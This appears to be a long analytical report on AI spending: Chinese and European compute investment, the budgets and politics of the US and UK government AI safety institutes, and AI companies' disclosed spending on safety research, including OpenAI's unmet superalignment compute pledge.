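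The largest spending plan by a Chinese company is also the least certain. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, was discussing that sum for 2026. ByteDance isn't listed, so it publishes no quarterly accounts that would confirm the spending. Moody's cited the Bloomberg report, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. If Moody's counted the full $70 billion, ByteDance's plan makes up to half of its Chinese total for 2026.

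According to published accounts, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent about 132 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) in the quarter to June 2026, while Alphabet alone spent $44.9 billion.

Some wider estimates are hard to compare with these. Bank of America forecast in August 2025 that AI capital expenditure across China might reach $98 billion that year, according to The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. The investment bank CICC put private and state spending at $165 billion in China and $563 billion in the United States, but The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026) gives the period only as "recent years".

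Spending also exaggerates the gap in computing capacity between the United States and China, because land and construction cost less in China. The International Energy Agency put data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 at 52 gigawatts in the United States and 28 in China, a ratio of less than two to one. However, these figures include data centres built for ordinary websites before the AI boom.

### State plans and state banks

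China's government has announced much larger sums, mostly for periods of several years.

| Announced sum | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Five years | A national network of data centres |
| At least 5 trillion yuan | Five years | The same network and the power grid for it |
| 3.8 trillion yuan | 2026–2030 | All information infrastructure, including data centres |
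| At least 1 trillion yuan | Five years from 2025 | Finance for AI companies from the state-owned Bank of China |
| $11 billion | No period given | A technology fund at ICBC, another state-owned bank |
| $8 billion | No period given | A national fund for the AI industry |

These sums overlap, so adding them would count some of the money more than once. The 3.8 trillion yuan in an industry ministry plan, reported in Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026), probably includes much of the 2 trillion. A bank's promise to lend also differs from a grant because borrowers must repay the loan. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2026) cites the ICBC and national funds as examples of a deliberate push to expand computing, but the size of a fund doesn't show how much of it has gone into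 data centres.

China's draft 2 trillion yuan plan for AI data centres has received the most attention. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported in June 2026 that state-owned telecoms companies would run most of the centres. Government bonds and state investment funds would provide most of the money, and bank loans and private capital the rest. Alibaba's and Tencent's own spending would be additional.

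But Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials gave the same figure in January 2025. Their figure was a forecast of the total investment a building programme would bring about, which could include private money. If the draft reuses it, the draft may contain little new spending. The figure also can't be a response to the American surge of the two years that followed. Spread over five years, it comes to about $59 billion a year, or 8 percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026.

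While American companies increased their investment in 2025, Beijing was scaling back a boom in data-centre investment because of a slowing economy and too much capacity, Asia Times reported. The 2026 plans could still be a delayed reaction to American spending. A July commentary in Caixin Global (2026) urged the state to help China catch up with American AI investment, accepting wasteful projects in order to avoid falling behind. That is an action-reaction argument, but it came from a commentator rather than an official who controls spending.

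The government's own target suggests less urgency. China had 2,180 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2026, 177 percent more than a year earlier. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The ministry wants 9,800 exaflops by 2030. Reaching that by the end of 2030 would require growth of about 40 percent a year, far below the recent rate. Officials may have chosen a target they expected to beat, but a government trying to overtake the United States would have had reason to set a harder one.

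Domestic interests may also explain the state plans. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, argues that Beijing appears to want data centres to buy surplus wind and solar power. Renewable power companies would gain customers and inland provinces would gain investment, whatever America did. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* reports that President Xi Jinping visited a computing hub in Inner Mongolia in October 2026 and warned against disorderly expansion and ruinous competition. His warning suggests that local governments and companies were building for their own reasons.

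### What Alibaba responds to

Alibaba is the easiest Chinese company to follow because it publishes both a long-term plan and quarterly accounts. In February 2025 it promised to spend 380 billion yuan, then about $52 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. It spent 126 billion yuan, about a third of that, in the year to March 2026, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT). It spent another 118 billion in the next six months. If all of this counts towards the promise, Alibaba had used 64 percent of the money in half the time. Chief executive Eddie Wu had told analysts in May that the company would probably "overshoot" the target, as Deng reported.

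Alibaba gives commercial reasons for its faster spending. 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) quotes the company attributing a 60 percent rise in capital spending in the quarter to September to strong customer demand, more expensive chip components and irregular timing of purchases. Because components cost more, part of the increase bought no extra compute. The same problem appears in China's chip imports as a whole, which BOFIT reports rose 58 percent in value but only about 8 percent in volume in the first seven months of 2026.

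However, there was real demand for AI services. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services grew 53 percent in the September quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Across China, daily use of domestic AI models, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that models process), rose more than a thousandfold between early 2024 and March 2026. Technological opportunity can explain much of Alibaba's spending and much of Microsoft's.

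American policy also affected Alibaba, but in the opposite direction from the one expected in an arms race. Four days after Washington released its remote-access rule in November 2026, Wu said that changes in computing policy around the world might lead Alibaba to lower its long-term construction targets and total investment, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). In September, Alibaba had announced plans for more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. Wu still expected investment to peak in 2027 and early 2028, so any cut would come later.

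Low Chinese spending on compute is ambiguous evidence. A company may spend little because it feels no threat, because it can't obtain the chips, or because it lacks the money. The United States can make data centres harder for Alibaba to build by refusing to sell it chips, whereas it could not stop the Soviet Union from building missiles by refusing to sell it parts. Moody's notes that Chinese companies have smaller revenues and find it harder to raise capital than their American competitors, and Alibaba's free cash flow was negative by 34.5 billion yuan in the September quarter.

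### Wider use or a race to AGI

The State Council's AI+ Initiative aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, transport and public administration. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to the publication Transformer. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the initiative matched how Chinese leaders had thought about AI six years earlier, as a means to economic, political and social goals. If he is right, this approach is older than the American data-centre boom and can't be a reaction to it.

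The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, shows some official interest in AGI. It contains a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", though the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI", and exploring several paths is a cautious commitment. Transformer argued in spring 2026 that a serious state effort to build AGI would require centralised compute, and that Beijing had made no concerted move to centralise it.

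In September, China's industry ministry proposed clusters of up to 100,000 AI chips, and in October the Communist Party and the State Council issued guidelines for an integrated national computing network. A roadmap in November set a target for clusters of more than 10,000 chips, according to *China’s 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026).

Connecting data centres is not in itself an AGI project. A network can let a hospital in Shanghai use spare computers in Inner Mongolia, and City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push* says the ministry wants capacity for running models to follow demand from applications. The same network could combine distant chips to train one model. Liu Yunjie, a network scientist, reports tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98 percent as efficient as at a single site.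 If that held for the largest models, the government could concentrate compute without moving any chips. The clearest sign of an AGI project would be a decision to reserve a very large cluster for one laboratory.

Liu called computing power a matter of national security in an article for *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal. He is chief scientist of a laboratory that works on advanced networks, so he would gain from the investment he recommends. American officials have heard similar advice from people who would also gain from following it.

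Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's chips is stronger evidence against a race to AGI. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the others would import every good chip it could get. Beijing instead held back purchases of the H200, accepting less compute in the short term so that it would depend less on American suppliers later.

### Chips of China's own

The chip programme is the part of Chinese spending that most resembles a reaction to the United States. Its main public instrument is a national investment fund for semiconductors, often called the Big Fund, which has raised money three times:

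- 139 billion yuan in 2014, before any of the recent American controls
- 204 billion yuan in 2019, after American restrictions on the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei
- 344 billion yuan in 2024, after the controls on AI chips

China wanted its own chip industry before the United States restricted chip exports, so the export controls can't explain why the programme began. The fund's second round was 47 percent larger than the first, roughly matching China's economic growth over those five years. The third was 69 percent larger than the second, while the economy grew by a little over a third. This acceleration is consistent with a response to the controls, but three data points aren't enough to rule out other reasons. The fund also supports chips of every kind, not only those used for AI.

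Official ambitions have since grown. Exame, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that China wants to raise production from fewer than 20,000 wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, to 500,000 by 2030, at least a 25-fold increase. The draft data-centre plan would guarantee demand for the factories' output by reserving at least 80 percent of the technology for local suppliers such as Huawei.

A rule of this kind fits both explanations. Buying from Huawei protects China against another American ban and gives Huawei business that it might lose to Nvidia in open competition. The rule hurts Chinese AI developers, who would get more computing power from imported chips. A government that puts security ahead of its own leading companies' interests is behaving as the threat-driven explanation predicts. But Alibaba's interests have become mixed, because its chip unit, T-Head, which has filed to list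 its shares in Hong Kong, stands to gain from the same rule. In May 2026 a Chinese agency approved nine types of domestic AI chip for wider use, including ones from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads. The approval of so many makers counts against the idea that the policy exists only to benefit Huawei.

China's chip programme is a response to the threat of losing foreign supply. China appears to react much more to US export restrictions than to American companies' spending on data centres. A model that includes only the two countries' compute budgets would leave out this reaction.

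### Europe's public computers

In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues list this plan alongside Alibaba's $52 billion plan as part of a global AI arms race. Alibaba had spent the equivalent of about $36 billion by September 2026, whereas the €20 billion was a target for a partnership in which companies would pay much of the cost, and a gigafactory takes years to build.

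Europe's completed public purchases are far smaller. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, opened in September 2025 at a cost of about €500 million, including several years of operation. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, cost £225 million. Alphabet spends the combined cost of the two in about two days.

Britain also shows that announced spending may not happen. In August 2024 a new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, because its Conservative predecessor had promised the money without budgeting for it. In June 2025 Labour revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. The public finances and a change of government explain the cancellation better than a change in threat does, since neither China nor the AI industry had become less threatening in the summer of 2024.

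### Fear of dependence, industrial policy and demand

European governments usually justify these purchases by citing their reliance on American technology. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, published by the London research institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) describes a growing fear that reliance on foreign AI has become a serious vulnerability. She writes that governments are pursuing self-reliance even when it means higher costs or less mature technology. In this explanation, the threat driving the purchases comes from suppliers, many of them in an allied country.

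JUPITER and Isambard-AI both run on Nvidia chips, but public ownership still reduces dependence on the United States. An American cloud company can't cut off access to a computer it doesn't own, and the chips keep working after delivery. The owners will need new chips within several years, however, and will then depend again on Nvidia and on the US government's permission. Buying from Nvidia doesn't prove that European fears of dependence are insincere, because no European company sells a comparable chip. China's 80 percent rule would do more to end dependence, but only because China can buy chips from Huawei.

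*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper the Austrian Institute for International Affairs produced with Austria's defence ministry, argues that complete independence is unrealistic for nearly every country and recommends choosing and diversifying suppliers instead. Späth argues that most states don't need to build leading models, because open models that anyone can download have usually caught up within months. On that view, fear of dependence is a good reason to own computers that can run such models, but a weaker reason to build gigafactories for training new ones.

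Industrial policy explains the EU's choice of computing sites better than threat does. By October 2025 the EU had chosen sites in 16 member states for 19 "AI factories", which are centres built around public supercomputers. Training a leading model is easier with many chips in one place, but spreading the sites gives more governments a local project to support. Local access also helps universities and small companies, so the spread isn't necessarily wasteful.

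Demand from European companies is harder to judge. The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in gigafactories in 2025, from data-centre operators, telecoms companies, power suppliers and investors, among others. Many of these respondents would be selling computing capacity, and the prospect of public money gave them a reason to respond. Advance orders from companies that want to use the computers would be better evidence of demand.

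The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that governments should not spend scarce public funds on a lucrative industry. It recommends removing obstacles such as slow permits and queues for grid connections. If European customers want the capacity, companies should then build it at their own expense. If companies still refused, the gigafactories would look more like industrial policy than a response to unmet demand. But a government might pay for security that customers don't value enough to buy.

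### A comparison of the two leaders

*Pathways to Technological Hegemony*, a study by Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra, compares the United States and China to find what makes a country a leader in AI, as Inkstick's *Why the US and China are Leading the AI Race* explains. The study concludes that government investment and military integration are the most decisive factors. If that were right, countries would need heavy public spending to lead, so it would be more than a favour to contractors.

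The researchers used Qualitative Comparative Analysis, a method for finding which combinations of conditions go with an outcome. They scored each country yes or no on five conditions: regulatory policy, government investment, private-sector dynamism, military integration and dependence on foreign semiconductors. A condition counts as necessary if every leader has it, and as sufficient if every country that has it is a leader.

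The study compares only the United States and China, which both lead, so any condition they share passes both tests. Having nuclear weapons or more than 300 million people would also pass. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, and two countries can show at most two of them. The study includes no country that spent heavily and failed to lead, so it can't show that spending makes the difference.

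Two cases can show that a condition is unnecessary if one leader lacks it, but only if the scores are accurate. The researchers scored the United States as dependent on foreign semiconductors and China as less so, and concluded that dependence doesn't decide who leads. Yet China imported $362 billion of chips and related components in the first seven months of 2026. Many of those went into products for export, but a yes-or-no score doesn't show how much Chinese AI developers still need foreign technology. The researchers also found that a thriving private technology sector isn't essential, which requires a leader without one. They presumably scored China that way, yet Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance pay for much of the compute there.

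The scores also don't show whether military integration helps a country lead or a leading industry gives its army something worth buying. American history offers evidence for both. Bego notes that Cold War defence contracts helped create Silicon Valley. In 2024, however, the four large American companies' capital expenditure was about 140 times the Pentagon's AI request, and the Pentagon's large requests came later. Separating the two explanations would require dated spending figures and data on countries that don't lead. The researchers suggest adding the European Union, Japan and India. If the EU scored "yes" on government investment without leading, such investment would no longer count as sufficient for leadership.

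## Government safety institutes in the United States and Britain

Britain buys far less compute than the United States, but its government spends several times as much on testing AI systems. The two countries' institutes are a good comparison because they do similar work and both governments announced them around the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Both institutes test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking computers or helping to make biological weapons. They rely on the same companies, most of them American, to hand over models voluntarily.

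Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order a company to change a model, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that UK AISI has more influence. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director was once chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Companies choose what to include in these reports, and CAISI may have given them findings in private, so the reports are only a rough measure of the two institutes' work.

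### Budgets and staff

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST's other AI staff do research and write technical standards.

| Fiscal year | CAISI | All AI work at NIST | Posts in all AI work at NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | | |
| 2025 | $10 million | $51 million | 81 |
| 2026 | up to $10 million, plus about $5 million borrowed | $56 million | 93 |
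| 2027, requested | $27 million | $73 million | 127 |

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law. In it, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research but "up to" $10 million on CAISI, the office that tests the most powerful models. NIST, however, lists CAISI's current budget as $11 million.

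The Technology Modernization Fund, which finances computer projects in federal agencies, lent CAISI $10 million over two years. A loan is a weaker commitment than an appropriation because CAISI may have to repay it from later budgets, and repaying all of it would take a year's appropriation. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that in February 2024 the fund's managers began requiring agencies to repay at least half of new investments, and that they have favoured full repayment since May 2025.

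Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's money and more than three times its staff. The funding ratio counts the loan, since six times $15 million is $90 million, roughly the value of UK AISI's £66 million a year. Regular funding alone differs eightfold. On Transformer's figures, UK AISI also has nearly twice as much money per employee, which it can spend on compute, contractors and research grants. These ratios are for the summer of 2026 and don't show whether British funding had risen after earlier incidents.

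CAISI is limited by hiring as well as money. NIST had $51 million for AI in 2025 but obligated only $38 million of it, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. It had 81 AI posts, but its staff worked the equivalent of only 67 full-time jobs. President Trump had frozen federal hiring that January, which probably explains some of the shortfall. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, also told Congress that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more at private companies, FedScoop reports. Among the new posts NIST has requested, the best-paid scientists would earn about $169,000 a year. A larger appropriation would therefore pay for more testing only if CAISI could also hire.

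### The administration's request

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million in fiscal 2027 and to pay for 34 new posts. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal 2026) gives the new total as $28 million, apparently because it includes a $0.9 million inflation adjustment that covers all of NIST's AI work.

The administration wanted to cut almost everything else at NIST. Its request for the whole agency was 54 percent below the 2026 budget, or 28 percent below excluding the local projects that members of Congress had added. Quantum research would lose 32 percent and biotechnology 35 percent. AI was the only programme for which NIST requested an increase. Budget inertia can't explain that choice, and neither can the attack on Hugging Face, which happened three months later.

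NIST justified the increase by citing threats from foreign rivals, hazards from AI models and commercial interests. CAISI would test American and foreign models for hacking abilities and for chemical and biological dangers, and would analyse leading Chinese models. It would also help secure America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing, and the other $5 million for research, published evaluations and the promotion of AI that "protects free speech and American values".

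An official worried mainly about hazards would have had little reason to include marketplace dominance or free speech. Such an official would also have hesitated to take $4.5 million from NIST's cybersecurity and privacy work, as the administration proposed, since hacking was one of the dangers CAISI was to test for. But the proposed cut was only 5 percent, and most of the new money for CAISI would pay for testing. The request is therefore stronger evidence that officials were responding to danger than its wording suggests, although much of the danger they had in mind came from China.

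Supporters of more testing also use the race argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to House appropriators that fully funding NIST's AI work was critically important to "maintaining the United States' edge". The letter suggests that safety advocates expected appropriators to give more weight to competition than to hazards.

### Before and after the attack on Hugging Face

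On 25 June 2026, less than four weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack, the House science committee voted 29–0 for the bill that would write CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would provide $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That was $7 million less than the administration had requested for 2027, even though members of both parties wanted CAISI to have more.

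House procedure explains the low figure better than doubt about the danger does. The House Appropriations Committee caps what new bills may authorise, and the cap for CAISI was $20 million, according to Transformer. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that amount insufficient but withdrew his amendment for $100 million, saying that nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, also supported a larger sum but did not want to endanger the bill. According to the committee, Obernolte withdrew a second amendment that would have let CAISI hire as many technical experts as its work required.

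OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. At a hearing the next day, Obernolte repeated his call for about $100 million a year, and Kratsios agreed that CAISI could benefit from more resources. The House Science Committee had called the hearing to discuss the 2027 research budget rather than the attack, and its briefing paper, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), already described the proposed increase to $27 million. Kratsios named no larger sum, so he was defending a request the administration had made in April.

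The attack may still have persuaded legislators who had paid little attention to CAISI. Evidence of that would have to come from the appropriations bills, because Obernolte's bill would not itself provide money.

### The 2027 spending bills

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) sent its bill to the full House on 15 May, two months before the attack. The committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* puts NIST's research funding at $725 million, excluding local projects. That is $119 million less than in 2026 and slightly less than the administration requested. To give CAISI its full increase within that total, NIST would have to cut other research deeply, as the administration had proposed.

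The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, compared with the administration's $854 million, and named AI among the fields the money should support. The committee's summary gives no amount for CAISI. The draft bill is dated 12 November, almost four months after the disclosure, so senators had time to respond. But its first page still has a June date, which suggests that staff began drafting before the attack and may have settled some of the amounts then.

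In papers accompanying the bill that funds the Treasury, Senate appropriators also warned that AI models could endanger the financial system by exploiting software flaws that banks don't yet know about. They told the Treasury to brief them on the danger within 180 days. But they proposed keeping the Treasury's main cybersecurity account at its 2026 level of $59 million, MeriTalk reports.

By early December, neither chamber's figures for NIST had become law. The stopgap law that ran until 11 December dated from 2 September, six weeks after the disclosure. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) cites congressional researchers who said the stopgap continued military construction largely at 2026 levels, which is how such laws usually treat other programmes too. At $10 million a year, CAISI would receive about $2 million for the 72 days the law covers.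 If Obernolte's bill did not pass before the current Congress ended in early January, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The eventual amount for 2027 will be better evidence of motives than the delay is. Another $10 million would be consistent with inertia. An increase to about $27 million would be weak evidence of a response to the attack, because Congress would be accepting a request written before it. A much larger sum would be hard to explain without the events of 2026. The next presidential request, for fiscal 2028, will be another test. Gates and Szakal's timetable shows that officials were still setting that request's priorities in June, so the administration had time to take the attack into account.

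Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, expects long periods of little change with short bursts of legislation between them, which could follow incidents that frighten officials or hurt people. If he is right, both inertia and threat affect the budget, which would stay at $10 million until a frightening enough event changed it. This account is plausible but hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that an incident wasn't frightening enough if Congress does nothing after it.

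### What the companies want from CAISI

Some AI companies have supported more funding for CAISI or for NIST, the agency that houses it, which is evidence against the idea that they are keeping CAISI small. In 2025 AI companies joined universities and campaigners in a letter asking for more money for NIST, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which organised it. OpenAI has also asked for more money for CAISI. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports that the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported a Senate bill to give CAISI a legal basis. Even City Journal, a magazine published by a free-market think tank, took CAISI's side in *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026).

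Companies have good reasons to want a competent tester that cannot give them orders. Government staff know things about weapons and foreign hackers that most companies don't, and a federal test can reassure customers. A federal office also helps companies argue that states should not write their own AI laws. Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, drafted the Great American AI Act, which would have authorised $100 million for a larger CAISI and overridden many state laws. Most Democrats thought it overrode too many, and their opposition, rather than industry hostility to testing, all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress.

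Companies give up little by supporting a voluntary tester. One section of the draft would require leading AI companies to use an outside auditor licensed by CAISI, though they could still ignore the auditor's advice. Companies' lobbying on that section would be better evidence of their attitude to safety testing than their letters about NIST's budget.

CAISI's worst setbacks in 2026 came from administration decisions unrelated to its budget. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of the office. In May the Commerce Department deleted a page about CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. That would be a political interest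 rather than industry opposition to tests, since Anthropic was one of the companies affected.

Keeping test results secret protects companies whose models did badly and puts those whose models did well at a disadvantage. Secrecy can also serve security, since a detailed report on a model's weaknesses might help an attacker. But when the administration asked Congress for more money for CAISI, the only performance measure NIST gave was the number of reports CAISI would publish in 2027, eight with the increase and four without it. If the publication ban continues, CAISI will miss both targets, and a legislator looking for savings could cite the missing reports to justify cutting its budget.

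Officials also made important decisions about dangerous models without relying much on CAISI. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but its findings apparently had little effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another White House official argued for terms closer to what the industry wanted. The government took some notice of the hazard, so CAISI's small budget understates official concern. Business leaders had more influence over that decision than CAISI did, which supports commercial interest as an explanation for CAISI's lack of authority more than for its lack of money.

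Moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department might reduce that influence, since the department's main task is to promote economic growth. Obernolte's bill would order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST but keeping it within Commerce, either in another part of the department or as a separate agency. Some legislators have considered the Energy, State or Defense Departments instead. The Energy Department already has an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing, and a military department would probably give more weight to China. A move would therefore change which danger CAISI's managers cared about most, even if its budget stayed the same.

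### Why Britain spends more

The Bletchley Park summit can't explain why Britain's institute received so much more money than the American one, which dates from the same summit. As host, Britain had a reason to show safety work of its own. But in April 2023, about six months before the summit, it had already announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its institute. That money was also meant to help Britain build and use AI, so the taskforce began partly as industrial policy.

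The summit may have made the British budget more durable. When the government set up the institute, it promised to maintain funding at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute still needed it. Labour kept the institute after winning power in July 2024, even though it shelved the previous government's large computing projects. This suggests that the budget did not depend on Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who hosted the summit. Labour may have kept the institute because it was still concerned about hazards, or it may have simply continued a budget that happened to start high.

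Britain also has fewer large AI companies that might object. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company. A small domestic industry may make generous funding easier, but it isn't enough to produce it. Canada's AI industry is also small, yet in 2024 the country announced only C$50 million over five years for its own safety institute. That is about US$7 million a year, less than CAISI receives and less than a tenth of the British figure.

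A bid for influence better explains the difference between Britain and Canada. British officials can't control companies based in California, and Britain's market is too small for a threat of strict rules to have much effect. Skilled testers give officials early access to unreleased models and give companies a reason to listen to them. OpenAI and Anthropic have included UK AISI's findings in their reports, which suggests that this has worked. A country that expects danger from foreign models has good reason to want influence over the people who build them, so this motive is compatible with fear of hazards. The interest-driven explanation would require evidence that officials valued the prestige more than the findings, for example that they chose tests companies would welcome over tests that might expose a serious flaw.

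Differences between the two political systems probably also matter. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually fund what it proposes, but an American president has to persuade Congress. That is why the Trump administration could ask for $27 million while CAISI continued at about $10 million. Congress explains only part of the funding gap, though, because UK AISI would still have about three times as much money as CAISI if Congress granted the whole request.

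The comparison may also understate American spending. Intelligence agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories can test AI models without calling it safety work, and their spending on these tests may be secret. If that spending were counted, spending on any similar work at Britain's GCHQ would have to be counted too.

### From "safety" to "security"

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later, the US also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Obernolte's bill would change "Standards" to "Security".

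The institutes' priorities changed along with their names, but the two governments disagreed on some of them. Britain ruled out work on freedom of speech, while the Trump administration made protecting it one of the purposes of CAISI's proposed increase. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists other American tasks, including setting technical standards for high-security data centres and removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guide to managing AI risks. Both countries kept tests for hacking and biological weapons as part of the work.

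There is little sign so far that changing an institute's name has helped it obtain money. A new name could do so without any change in the danger, because politicians who fear China may find "security" easier to support than "safety". But Britain promised steady funding more than a year before it chose its institute's new name. The US administration asked for much more money ten months after its own change, and described part of the work as finding national security threats, but Congress had not provided the increase by early December.

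## Companies' own spending on safety

AI companies have most of what safety research needs: unreleased models, the engineers who built them, and chips for running experiments. But they publish much less about their safety work than about their data centres. Accounting rules require listed companies to report their spending on buildings and equipment, but not to report safety spending separately.

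### The published figures

Anthropic has released one of the few figures that outsiders can use to judge a company's spending on safety. Safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research that AI systems carried out themselves took about 12 percent. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers disclose how they divide their compute.

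The 6 percent is a share of research compute only, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute, including the chips that serve customers, must be smaller. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If 50 percent of that paid for research, safety's share would be about $300 million for the quarter. If 25 percent did, it would be about $150 million, which is 15 times what CAISI receives in a year. Both estimates assume that one week in July was typical, and neither includes salaries.

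Changes in safety's share of the budget show more clearly whether Anthropic is responding to danger than changes in the amount, because the amount can grow with the company. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and its annual rate is now about 90 times that. If safety had stayed at 6 percent of the research budget, and research had stayed a constant share of total spending, spending on safety compute would also have grown about 90-fold without anyone deciding that AI had become more dangerous.

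Anthropic also decided for itself what to count as safety. Training a model to stay within its instructions makes it both less dangerous and easier to sell, so a company could reasonably count that work as either safety or product development. Outside checks were still only planned when Anthropic published its figures.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job so that auditors can check how much compute goes to making AI more capable. They think a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version of their method, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be precise enough to check the 66 percent capability share in their example of a company that is not slowing down, but might not be precise enough to check a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

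Other disclosures cover only parts of the safety work. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI created for independent research. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in less than two hours, although a grant to outsiders is weak evidence of what OpenAI spends on its own staff.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In the best-known pledge of safety spending, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured as of 5 July 2023 to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published that day, announced a team that would try to solve the problem within four years.

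OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received anything close to 20 percent. The team got a much smaller amount through the company's quarterly budget. When it asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused.

The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that the team got around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, OpenAI was not yet behind schedule when it closed the team. OpenAI had also promised the compute to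 the problem and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company.

OpenAI's promise covered only 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so even if kept in full, it would soon have amounted to a much smaller share of the company's compute. According to Josh You's figures, OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. If its stock of compute grew at the same rate, the promised compute would equal about 7 percent of the stock after one year, 2 percent after two and less than 1 percent after three.

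Kahn's sources were anonymous, and safety researchers have their own reasons to want more chips. But Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

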